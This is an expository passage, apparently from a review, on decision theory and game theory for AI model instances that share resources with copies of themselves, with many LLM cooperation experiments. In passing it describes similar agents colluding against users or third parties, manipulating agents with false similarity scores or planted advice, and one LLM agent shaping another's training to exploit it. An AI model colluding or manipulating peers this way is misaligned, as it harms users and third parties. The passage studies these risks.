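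Suppose A thinks that the two decisions match 95% of the time, whatever A decides. Then p is 0.95 and q is 0.05, so keeping to its share is worth 2.85 and taking more is worth 1.2. If A thinks they match only half the time, its decision is no evidence about B's, and keeping to its share is worth 1.5 while taking more is worth 3. A should keep to its share if it thinks the decisions match more than 5/7 (about 71%) of the time.

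Sharing a policy doesn't guarantee a high match rate, because each instance makes its own random draw from π. If A knew that copies in its position keep to their share half the time, its own draw would be no evidence about B's. A's decision is evidence about B's only if A is unsure what π does. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that copies in this position keep to their share 95% of the time or 5% of the time. If A finds that it is keeping to its share, the probability that B does too is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. If A finds that it is taking more, that probability is 0.095. Keeping to its share is then worth about 2.7 to A's user, compared with 1.4 for taking more.

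### Whether A should act on it

Philosophers disagree about whether this calculation is a good reason to keep to one's share. Under evidential decision theory, it is. In the summary by Meulemans and colleagues, an evidential agent picks the action it would most like to learn it had taken. A causal agent judges an action only by what it causes. Since A's choice has no effect on B's, a causal agent uses the same probability p for both actions. Taking more is then worth 1 + 4p and keeping to its share is worth 3p, so taking more is better by 1 + p, however similar the two instances are.

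Causal theorists argue that evidential reasoning confuses a sign of something with a cause of it. Suppose a fault in the cluster slows everyone's jobs and also tends to make instances take more than their share. Taking more is then a sign of the fault, but an instance that kept to its share to avoid this sign would lose computing time without making the fault any less likely. On the causal view, an instance makes the same mistake if it keeps to its share because a copy will probably do the same. A's choice doesn't affect B's, so A would lose 1 or 2 points by keeping to its share, whatever B does.

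Defenders of evidential reasoning can answer that the two cases differ. The fault presumably affects A's choice through something A can notice, such as its own slow jobs. Once A has taken the slow jobs into account, its choice is no further evidence of a fault, so an evidential agent would take more too. But A's link to its copy is the reasoning itself, and A can't take the outcome of its reasoning into account before it has finished reasoning.

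Evidential theorists can point out that evidential agents get 3 each when they meet their copies, while causal agents get 1 each. Causal theorists reply that this comparison is unfair, because the evidential agent was lucky to meet a co-player that kept to its share, and it would have got 5 against that co-player by taking more.

Meulemans and colleagues also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases in which causal theory leads an agent to make inconsistent choices over time and evidential theory doesn't. Something similar can happen to copies. Before the night begins, even a causal agent would want π to keep to its share in round ten, because choosing π determines what both copies do. Once round ten arrives, the same agent would want to depart from π, because by then it controls only its own action.

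Other theories lie between these two. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn allows for causal links between the agents' decision processes and holds that cooperation can then be rational. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, which treats the actions of two copies as logically linked because they are outputs of the same computation.

A developer that trains π faces an easier question than an instance in round ten, because the developer's choice causes both A's and B's actions. To predict B, A doesn't need to know which decision theory is right, only which one π tends to follow.

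### An equilibrium for players that are partly alike

Few co-players are exact copies with the same instructions. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for players with any degree of similarity b between 0 and 1. Suppose both players follow strategy s and one of them considers switching to s′. It assumes that the other would make the same switch with probability b and would otherwise stay with s. Both playing s is a b-similarity equilibrium if no switch looks profitable on this assumption:

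u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s)

Here u(x, y) is the payoff to a player that uses x against y. At b = 0 the other player never joins the switch, and the condition is that of a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 it always joins, so the players must use whichever common strategy is best for both.

If both instances keep to their shares of the budget, A's user gets 3. If A switches to taking more, B also switches with probability b, and A's user gets 1. If B doesn't switch, A's user gets 5. The expected payoff to A's user from switching is b + 5(1 − b) = 5 − 4b, which is no more than 3 if b is at least 1/2.

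When both instances take more, A's user gets 1. If A switches and keeps to its share, its user gets 3 if B switches too and nothing if B doesn't. B switches too with probability b, so A's user gets 3b on average, and A gains nothing by switching if b is at most 1/3. If b is between 1/3 and 1/2, it isn't stable for both to take more or for both to keep to their shares.

These figures assume that an instance either switches completely or not at all. The definition also allows randomised strategies, which are harder to rule out. Suppose both instances are keeping to their shares and A considers taking more with a small probability ε. If B joins, it also takes more with probability ε, but it draws independently, so the two will almost never take more at once. A's user gains 2 if only A takes more (probability about ε) and loses 3 if only B does (probability about bε), so the change benefits A's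 user unless b is at least 2/3. If both are instead taking more and A considers keeping to its share with probability ε, its user loses 1 if only A does so and gains 4 if only B does, with the same probabilities as before, so taking more is stable only if b is at most 1/4.

| | Complete switches only | Randomised switches too |
|---|---|---|
| Both keeping to their shares is stable | from b = 1/2 | from b = 2/3 |
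| Both taking more is stable | up to b = 1/3 | up to b = 1/4 |

When b is between 1/4 and 2/3, each instance in equilibrium keeps to its share with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is 2/3 when b is 1/2. Kundu and colleagues mostly used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in their own experiments, instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With the payoffs they used, all four thresholds in the table become 1/2.

The b-similarity equilibrium is less useful in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, n equally similar players could each gain at most a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the payoff range if they all switched to another common strategy. At b = 0.95, this limit is 5% for two players but 54% for 16, so it guarantees little for the largest team that Paliskara and colleagues studied. Some games with three or more actions have no b-similarity equilibrium.

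### Adding different plans

A and B have the same weights but may have different plans. Suppose instances with the same plan would make the same switch 95% of the time, and instances with different plans don't influence each other's reasoning. If the probability that the plans match is m, then b is 0.95m. For both to keep to their shares, b must be at least 1/2, so m must be at least 0.5/0.95, or 53%. If the instances can also randomise, m must be at least 70%.

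A's inferences about B's plan therefore affect how strongly A can treat its own decision as evidence about B's. In the earlier example, A's probability that B was a sharer like itself rose from 0.67 to 0.77 and then fell to 0.52. If those were the probabilities that the plans match, b would rise from 0.63 to 0.73 and then fall to 0.49. Only 0.73 is high enough to pass both tests, and 0.49 fails both.

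The 53% figure assumes that B keeps to its share when it doesn't follow A's switch, which makes B tempting to exploit. If B would instead take more whenever it doesn't reason as A does, A has less to gain by taking more, and a 35% chance of matching plans is enough to make it worthwhile for A to keep to its share. A therefore needs less similarity to justify restraint towards a co-player that is otherwise selfish than towards one that is otherwise fair.

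### Working out how similar the co-player is

In Kundu and colleagues' model, b is given. An agent could also infer it, as the self-predicting agents in Meulemans and colleagues' 2025 paper do. These agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, by contrast, their behaviour is the best response to the actual similarities.

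An agent may never test its belief that a copy will choose as it does. Suppose A and B both keep to their shares every night, and A does so because it thinks that if it took more, B would take more the same night. A's prediction that B will keep to its share comes true every time. But B's plan may be to keep to its share whatever A does. If so, A is wrong about what would happen if it took more, and nothing it sees will correct it.

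Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, applied this theory to language-model agents in simple social dilemmas. When the agents planned optimally, they consistently settled into stable cooperation, whereas classical game theory predicts that both will defect. The proposed explanation is similarity inference, in which an agent judges from behaviour whether its partner is like itself and, if so, treats its own leaning towards cooperation as a sign that its partner leans the same way. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents' evidence came from either the full record of their games with each other or a record of how both had played against the same scripted opponents.

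The inference is an ordinary Bayesian update. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be similar to A or unrelated. A similar B would make the same choice as A 95% of the time, and an unrelated B would do so 50% of the time. Each match then multiplies the odds of similarity by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and each mismatch divides them by 10. After five matches, the probability that B is similar is 0.96. But matches are weak evidence if nearly everyone would have made the same choices. If an unrelated B would match A 90% of the time, five matches raise the probability only from 0.50 to 0.57.

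A record of games between A and B is harder to interpret than a record of each playing separately against the same scripted opponent. If B keeps to its share whenever A does, B may reason as A does, or it may be matching what A did in the previous round. If it is matching, A's choice in round ten is no evidence about B's choice in that round. When they play separately, B can't be reacting to A, so matching can't explain why their choices agree.

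### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason in this way without a record to learn from. They told nine models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and that both agents wanted to maximise their own points. The models then played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten samples at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

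| Model | What happened as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Cooperation rose from 0% to 100%, and became complete somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity |
| GPT 5.4 mini | It defected at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | It chose at random throughout, with cooperation rising slowly |

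The six models in the first row behaved roughly as the theory predicts, though most started cooperating only above 50% similarity, the level at which cooperation becomes stable. Gemini, with its reasoning effort set to high, switched to cooperating at exactly 50%. Kundu and colleagues also raised the rewards for cooperation, which lowered the predicted threshold to 20% in one version and 10% in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%.

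The models' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to do well for themselves. A judge model found self-interest in the reasoning of every model in every scenario, and hardly any concern for the players' combined payoff. When similarity was high, it found superrational arguments in up to 96% of responses. But GPT 5.4 mini, when told that the other agent was 100% similar, argued that defection was the better reply to either action and that both players would therefore defect.

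Causal and evidential reasoners can both assume that the other player will reach the same conclusion as they do. A causal reasoner works out its own conclusion first and then assigns it to the copy, while an evidential reasoner compares the outcomes of each conclusion they might both reach. The same model can use either argument. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku defected in one response because both players would see that defection was dominant, and cooperated in another because cooperation was worth 1.6 and defection 1.4. Kimi also gave both answers at 50%. Even if A knows that B has the same weights and the same goal, A may not know which argument B will settle on.

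The prompt's wording and the number of players also affected cooperation. When the prompt stated the percentage by which the agents were "different" rather than "similar", Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude Haiku always defected. With three players, only Gemini still cooperated at high rates, while DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time. If instances are sensitive to wording, two copies whose users describe the same co-player differently may well make different choices.

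### Similarity scores without a basis

A similarity score should affect A's decision only if it helps predict how B will act in this game. To test whether models make this distinction, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from one of ten sources. Seven were published tests, on subjects from moral dilemmas to everyday interests. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment itself, and two were comparisons of die rolls or coin tosses unrelated to the models.

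The source of the score made little difference, even though the prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant it was. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated more as the random scores rose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, yet when a random score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Claude Haiku's drop in cooperation at high similarity disappeared once the prompt named any source, so the original wording may have caused it.

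Next, the researchers computed real similarity scores for pairs drawn from five models. One method was to count how often the two models gave the same answers. The other was to have a model read its co-player's answers and reasoning and judge how similar they were, without seeing its own answers. Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was the rate of agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the models' answers often differed but the models still judged themselves highly similar. The judgements depended more on the model doing the judging than on the model being judged, and were consistently lower when the judge saw the answers without the reasoning. A model may therefore mistake a familiar style of argument for a tendency to reach the same decisions.

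The models' payoffs depended on the method used to score their similarity. A payoff of 1 means that both models defected, and 2 means that both cooperated. The average payoff was 1.02 when the scores came from agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, and 1.62 when they came from the models' own judgements on the same test. The higher payoff was better for both players, but the models reached it by relying on a similarity that their answers didn't show. Disagreement on hard academic questions is also poor evidence about cooperation, so the low scores may have been no more informative than the high ones.

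### Telling models that the other player is a copy

In practice, an instance is more likely to learn the name of its co-player's model than a percentage. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested the effect of a name in a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, every player got 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which grew by 60% before the players divided it equally. They told some models they were playing "another AI agent" and others they were playing themselves. In the system prompt, they asked a model to put the common good first, asked it to maximise its own points, or gave it only the rules.

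In the first study, every model played a different model, whatever the prompt said. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. When both players had the selfish prompt, telling them they were playing themselves made all four models contribute more, by 2.0 to 3.3 points per round. When both had the prompt about the common good, it made all four contribute less, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Superrationality would predict the increase but not the decrease. Long and Teplica suggest that models with the cooperative prompt may have been wary of defection.

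However, the effect was fragile. In a second study, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the partner's name every round and no longer asked the models to reason before they chose. For pairs with the selfish prompt, the increases shrank to 0.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Sonnet 4, and Llama and Qwen now contributed slightly less when they believed they were playing themselves.

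A third study used four real copies of one model, all with the same prompt. When Sonnet 4 knew that the others were copies, it contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round with the cooperative prompt, but its contributions did not change significantly with the selfish prompt. Selfish copies of Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more, while selfish copies of Llama gave significantly less. None of the studies gave real copies different instructions, which is A and B's situation.

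A model could respond to a co-player's name because it identifies with copies of itself or because it expects them to reason as it does. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated these explanations in a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the co-player's decisions were correlated with their own. The apparent effects of self-recognition came from this expected correlation rather than identity. This fits the theory, in which only the correlation matters. It also means that a model can cooperate with a copy it doesn't regard as itself. The models in Hao and Ho's study rarely regarded their copies as themselves.

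A model may also take "like you" to mean "as clever as you". Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to play a game won by whoever guesses closest to two thirds of the average guess. Each further step of reasoning about the others leads to a lower guess, and the only Nash equilibrium is 0. In 21 of the models, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. These models' guesses averaged 5.4 against other AI models and 3.7 against "AI models like you". This shows only that the models expected opponents like themselves to reason further, though Kim interprets it as self-awareness. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that expectation can work against cooperation, since a model that thinks its copy is a perfect game theorist may expect it to defect.

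Labels can also influence models when the labels carry no useful information. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families had to elect a leader or agree on whom to remove. All the agents had the same goal, and none gained anything by favouring its own family. When they could see each other's families, they split into factions along those lines in every experiment. The same happened when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, and the factions mostly followed the false labels rather than the real models. No factions formed when there were no labels. Adding labels increased the number of rounds groups took by 30% on average and lowered their success rate from 96% to 81%.

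Za and colleagues' result and Del Giudice and colleagues' result can both be true. Models given explicit information about correlation may use it, while models that see only a label may still favour whoever shares it. Since Del Giudice and colleagues' agents had no conflict of interest, their behaviour is not evidence of superrational reasoning. But it means A can't conclude that B has reasoned about their similarity just because B treats A well after seeing the name of A's model.

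### When A's own decision is a poor guide to B's

A's decision is evidence about B's only if it comes from something the two have in common. In the earlier deadline example, A knows that copies take more with probability 0.9 if they have a deadline and 0.1 if not. If A has a deadline, it estimates a 0.75 probability that B has one too, so the probability that B takes more is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. A's decision doesn't change this estimate, because A has already taken its own deadline into account. Keeping to its share is worth 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to A's user and taking more is worth 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so taking more is better under both evidential and causal reasoning.

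A can check whether it would have made the same decision under the other instructions that B might have. If A is keeping to its share only because its user asked it to be considerate, its decision is weak evidence about a copy without that request. If A would have decided the same way under any of these instructions, the decision probably reflects π and is better evidence. But this check depends on how well A can predict its own behavior, which may be poorly.

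B's instructions may also contain an argument that A hasn't considered. B's user could write, "The other agent is a copy of you and will assume you decide as it does, so take more." If B follows this advice, the two instances no longer reason alike, and A's user gets nothing. A false similarity score could have the same effect, and Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use such scores to manipulate deployed agents.

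In some games, players do badly when they decide alike, as the nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 did when they all chose the same server. If A and B had to pick different servers and could not coordinate, the best strategy they could both use would be to choose at random, and they would still pick the same one half the time. In the game where B picks a server and A tries to block it, the two have opposite aims, so A can't infer B's choice by assuming they face the same decision.

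Even when A and B do reason alike, that may be bad for others. Kundu and colleagues point out that similar agents could use their similarity to collude against their users or third parties. If A and B were selling to the same customer, for example, the reasoning that leads both to keep to their shares of a budget could also lead both to keep their prices high.

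## Deciding whether to trust, test or decline

A can use B's actions, its messages or its similarity to A to estimate the probabilities of B's possible plans. A's right choice depends on both those probabilities and the payoffs.

Suppose A can lend B a large part of its budget for the end of the night. If B is a sharer, it returns the favour and A's user gains 3. If B is an opportunist, A's user loses 5. Declining is worth 0. If p is the probability that B is a sharer, the expected value of the loan is 3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5, so A should lend only if p is above 5/8. At p = 0.6, A should decline even though B is probably a sharer.

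In the earlier example with a prior of 2/3, a B that overdrew once in ten rounds was a sharer with probability 0.86, and the loan would be worth about 1.9 on average. After two overdraws the probability was 0.624, almost exactly the break-even value of 5/8, so it would hardly matter whether A lent. After three it was 0.30, and lending would lose 2.6 on average.

### What a test is worth

A can also look for more evidence before it decides. Suppose it leaves a little of its own budget unused for one round, which lowers its user's payoff by 0.2, and watches whether B takes it. Sharers leave the unused budget alone 90% of the time, and opportunists 30% of the time. A starts at p = 1/2, where lending has an expected payoff of −1, so without the test it would decline and get 0.

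B passes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If B passes, the probability that B is a sharer rises to 0.45/0.6 = 3/4, and the loan is worth 1. If B fails, the probability falls to 1/8 and A declines. The test is therefore worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, or 0.4 after subtracting its cost of 0.2.

If opportunists passed 80% of the time, a pass would raise the probability only to 0.45/0.85 = 0.53. A would decline whatever the result, so it would lose 0.2 by testing and gain nothing. A test is useful only if some result would change what A does. Here, opportunists must pass less than 46% of the time for the test's expected benefit to outweigh that loss.

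The test's value also depends on what A believes beforehand. With the original pass rates, the test is worth running if p is between about 0.40 and 0.87. Below that range, a pass is too unlikely or too unconvincing to justify testing. Above it, A does better to lend at once. At p = 1/2, knowing B's type for certain is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so no test can be worth more, and A should give up at most that much to read B's instructions.

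One test can make another worthwhile. After a pass, lending at once is worth 1, but repeating the test and lending only after a second pass is worth 1.45. This assumes that the two results are independent. They won't be if B passed the first time because it recognised the test, since an opportunist that wants the loan has a reason to pass every time. B may recognise the test easily because, as a copy of A, it might have thought of the same one. Before running a test, A should ask how often it would pass if it were an opportunist that knew what was at stake.

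### Planning with a list of plans

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* describes a general procedure for making such decisions, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). It combines Harsanyi's types with the mathematician Richard Bellman's rule that an action is worth its immediate payoff plus the value of the best course of action afterwards. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* also allows for random changes in the environment, but in a game without them the value of action a after history h is

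V(a | h) = Σ P(θ | h) Σ P(b | h, θ) · [u(a, b) + γ · max V(a′ | h, a, b)].

The first sum runs over B's possible plans θ, and the second over B's possible actions b. The payoff to A's user is u, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count. A would use the formula as follows:

1. It takes its current probability for each plan on its list.
2. For each action it could take, it works out how likely each of B's actions is under each plan.
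3. It adds the payoff from each pair of actions to the value of the best action A could take next.
4. To find that later value, it adds the imagined actions to the history and repeats the calculation. This includes updating the probabilities of the plans, as if B had really acted that way.
5. It weights the results by the probabilities from steps 1 and 2 and chooses the action with the highest total, picking at random if there is a tie.

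In step 4, HBA counts the information an action will bring as part of that action's value, so it needs no separate rule for when to experiment. In the loan example, if A looks only one step ahead, it values the test at −0.2 and declines. If it looks two steps ahead, it takes into account that it will lend after a pass and decline after a failure, so it values the test at 0.4.

The original version of HBA, by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, left out the update in step 4 and used the current probabilities throughout the look-ahead. An agent using this version would expect p to be 1/2 even after a pass, so it would never choose to test. It could still plan for how B would react to its actions.

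This kind of planning helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma that visitors to the London exhibition played. HBA looked up to ten rounds ahead, using a list of five plans such as "always cooperate" and "match the last move". In over 28% of games, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the rival algorithm. The rival learned how often a visitor cooperated after each outcome of the previous round, so it predicted poorly after outcomes it had seldom seen. HBA could use the plans on its list to predict what would happen after outcomes that had not occurred yet.

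The first of HBA's two main weaknesses is the amount of computation it needs. When two players choose between two actions, each round has four possible outcomes, so looking ten rounds ahead means considering more than a million histories. With 16 players, a single round has 65,536 outcomes. In practice, programs limit how many rounds they look ahead or consider only a sample of the histories.

The second weakness is that HBA can value information correctly only if B's plan is on the list. Otherwise, experimenting may be worthwhile even when HBA calculates that it isn't. A near match may be enough for good results, though. In a foraging game with three players, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy gave HBA a list with none of the other players' actual rules, only some similar ones. It still earned more than twice as much per step as three learning algorithms. Six people who played the same games did better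 than HBA, even when HBA was given the correct rules. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attributed this partly to people's greater ability to plan.

### Learning to infer and respond

An agent can also learn to infer and respond through training, without a list or an explicit calculation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 1 per round if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1.

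Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn at random. A learner was not told which kind of opponent it had and had to work this out from the history of the game. Its weights did not change while it played.

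Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, a network learned to predict whole games, including its own actions, and then shifted its predicted actions towards those that led to higher payoffs in simulated continuations. With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other.

The researchers then tested two changes to the training separately. In one version, learners played only against other learners. In the other, they still met both kinds of opponent, but at the start of each game they received either the fixed strategy's probabilities or a signal that the opponent was a learner. Both changes led to mutual defection, because learners had no reason to develop a general ability to infer strategies when their opponents weren't varied or were identified at the start.

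It may seem odd that agents cooperated less when they knew more about each other. Weis and colleagues explain it through extortion, in which one player exploits the other's willingness to adapt. They tested the explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, cooperating just enough to make cooperation the frozen agent's best response while defecting often enough to take the larger share.
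3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, first within games and then, as training changed the weights, from one game to the next.

With the standard training method, some pairs in the third stage later fell back into defection. Training against the full mixture of opponents gave more reliable results. The learners still had to respond to fixed strategies, so they stayed adaptable and kept responding to pressure from each other.

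The agents' cooperation was selective. Partway through training, they defected heavily against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate. The networks were far simpler than language models and played only one game. The results show that inference can lead to cooperation between selfish learners, but not that two instances with different instructions will come to cooperate in one night.

### How a co-player can exploit a good reader

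In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a player can force a fixed, unequal relation between the two players' scores. B could do this with the shared budget by using the following plan.

| What happened last round | Probability that B keeps to its share |
|---|---|
| Both kept to their shares | 11/13 |
| Only A took more | 1/2 |
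| Only B took more | 7/26 |
| Both took more | 0 |

Over a long game, B's user then gains three times as much above 1 per round as A's user does. If A always takes more, B ends up always taking more too, and each user gets 1 per round. If A always keeps to its share, B does so in 7 rounds out of 11, so A's user averages 1.91 and B's user averages 3.73.

If A infers this plan perfectly, its best response is to keep to its share every time, because 1.91 is better than 1. But B chose the plan knowing that A would read it correctly and adapt. When an agent always gives the best response to the plan it infers, its co-player can choose a plan for which that response favours the co-player. A copy of A is well placed to do this because it can ask how it would respond in A's place.

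A's main defence is to refuse unequal terms by always taking more. A's user then loses 0.91 per round, but B's user loses 2.73. If B adapts too, it has a strong reason to offer fairer terms, which is roughly what happened when the extorting agents met. If B's plan is fixed, refusal only makes both users worse off, so A needs to judge whether B can adapt before deciding how to respond.

People don't always give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a 2016 experiment in which an extorting program earned more against people than a generous program did when the people knew they were playing a program and played 500 rounds. People cooperated less with the extorting program if they didn't know it was a program or played only 60 rounds. A night of ten rounds gives B much less time to teach A that resisting doesn't help, though a copy may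 not need teaching.

Language models can exploit each other's learning even more severely during training. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two agents built on the same small model, Gemma 2 2B. An ordinary learner updated its weights after every 20-round game. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games, so training rewarded it for changing how the learner would play later. The shaper averaged 3.96 points per round, close to the maximum, and the learner averaged 0.10. When two ordinary learners played each other, each averaged 1.00.

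The learner would have got at least 1 per round by always defecting, so it did worse than A does against the extorting plan. The shaper had steered the learner's training towards a bad strategy, so the learner was not playing a best response. Giving an ordinary learner a longer record of the game did not produce this effect.

Shaping can also help both players. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation, the ordinary learner's score rose from 1.00 to 2.86. These agents chose single letters without written reasoning, and their weights changed between games. Instances such as A and B have fixed weights during the night, so this form of exploitation would matter mainly to a developer that trains models on their games with other agents.

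### Reciprocating according to inferred motives

Instead of choosing the best response to B's plan, A could let its concern for B's user depend on what it thinks B's motives are. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, studied an agent of this kind, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It maximises

own payoff + w × the other player's payoff,

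where w is the probability it gives to the other player being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. It starts with w = 0.5. If it can pay 1 to give the other player 3, it does so when 3w is more than 1, so it is generous at first and stops if w falls below 1/3. The surer it is of the other player, the more it will pay for the same benefit.

The agent interprets a refusal according to what came before. If the other player refuses to give on the first move, it is probably selfish. If it refuses just after the agent refused, it may be a reciprocator responding in kind. To tell the difference, the agent needs to know what the other player believes about it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless series of beliefs about beliefs by assuming that both players draw the same conclusions from what they have both seen.

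The same refusal matters less later in a relationship. Suppose the alternatives are a selfish type and one that always gives, each with a prior of 0.25, and every player does the opposite of what it intends 2.5% of the time. A refusal on the first move lowers w from 0.50 to 0.05. But if w has reached 0.95, with 0.04 on the type that always gives and 0.01 on the selfish one, a refusal lowers it only to 0.69. The agent then treats the refusal as probably an accident and keeps giving.

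Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put reciprocators, selfish players and unconditional givers into simulated populations of ten. Every decision had new costs and benefits, so no player could rely on a rule for one game. Each generation, players tended to copy those who had earned more. Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair made at least three decisions together. With nine decisions per pair, they stayed ahead of selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes.

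Reciprocators also did well when players met only once but could watch each other's games. They tolerated action error rates above 20%, but selfish players took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong. Players who had seen different things reached different conclusions while assuming that they agreed. Instances with private contexts could easily run into this problem. If A refuses a loan because of a crash that B can't see, B may take the refusal as selfish, and A may not realise that it needs to explain.

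In a standard repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with populations of 100, reciprocators were the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. Their rivals included tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and an extorting strategy. The simpler cooperative strategies failed when more than 10% of actions were mistakes, while reciprocators survived error rates two to three times as high.

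These simulations made inference easier than it would be for A. The reciprocators' lists contained every type in the population. The selfish players always chose the action with the highest immediate payoff and, unlike the opportunists in the reputation game, never behaved well early on to win trust. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without becoming one, but an opportunist needs to fake it only until it gets the loan.

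A different agent infers the other player's strategy and copies it. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested such an agent in a game with a shared resource. Cooperation produced a benefit of ten times its cost when the resource was in good condition and twice its cost when it was depleted, and any defection depleted it. The agent estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate after cooperation and after defection in each condition, then adopted the most probable strategy for the next round. Games lasted about ten rounds on average.

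Patra and colleagues compared Bayesian tit-for-tat with 16 simple strategies that reacted only to the other player's last move. A population of Bayesian players could keep out 10 of them if the resource recovered only after both players cooperated, 8 if one player's cooperation was enough, and 9 if the resource always recovered after one round. In a separate simulation that began with 100 players who always defected, cooperation rose much higher when Bayesian tit-for-tat was available. But they left out strategies that used tit-for-tat or always cooperated while the resource was in good condition, so Bayesian tit-for-tat did not have to compete with its strongest rivals.

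Two Bayesian tit-for-tat players sometimes defected on each other. Each tried to learn the other's strategy as if it were fixed, but the other was copying what it had inferred about the first, so their estimates never settled. This lowered their payoffs enough for unconditional cooperators to take over, and players who always defect could then exploit those cooperators. Two copies of a model that each wait to find out what the other is like could have the same problem.

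*Inferring to C or not to C* (2023), an earlier study of the Bayesian Reciprocator in a single game, found that the agent's success depended on how it responded to its updated beliefs. Good inference is of little use if the agent has a poor rule for acting on it. The Bayesian Reciprocator's rule has an advantage because two reciprocators start out generous, and each generous act makes them more confident in each other.

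### Wrongly trusting and wrongly refusing

A can make two kinds of mistake with the loan. If it trusts an opportunist, its user loses 5. If it refuses a sharer, its user misses out on 3. In general, A should trust if the probability that B deserves it is above

cost of wrong trust / (cost of wrong trust + cost of wrong refusal).

For one loan this gives 5/(5 + 3) = 5/8. The same formula gives the 1/17 from the ten-round budget game.

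| Decision | Cost of wrong trust | Cost of wrong refusal | Trust if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan | 5 | 3 | 5/8 |
| Ten loans, if the first reveals B's type | 5 | 30 | 1/7 |
| Restraint in the ten-round budget game | 1 | 16 | 1/17 |

The second row assumes that an opportunist keeps the first loan. A could then stop lending to an opportunist after losing 5, but continue to gain from lending to a sharer. If opportunists repay early loans to get later ones, A learns little from the first loan and the threshold is no longer 1/7. A can still limit its losses by making every loan small enough that an opportunist gains little by waiting.

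Better evidence lets A refuse fewer sharers and trust fewer opportunists, but changing the threshold reduces one of these mistakes only by increasing the other. Suppose A starts from the prior of 2/3, watches B for ten rounds, and then decides whether to make a single loan. If A lends only after at most one overdraw, it refuses 26% of sharers and trusts 15% of opportunists. If it also lends after two, it refuses only 7% of sharers but trusts 38% of opportunists. The average loss from mistakes is 0.78 in both cases, but more of it falls on users whose agents were honest and unlucky under the first rule, and more on A's own user under the second.

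A is also more likely to discover that it was wrong to trust B than that it was wrong to refuse. If it lends to an opportunist, it finds out when B keeps the loan, but if it refuses a sharer, it never sees the favour B would have returned. Its belief about B then stays the same, and it may refuse again. The refusal may also lower B's opinion of A, and if B then becomes less generous, A will have what looks like evidence that it was right to refuse.

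## How well language-model agents infer plans

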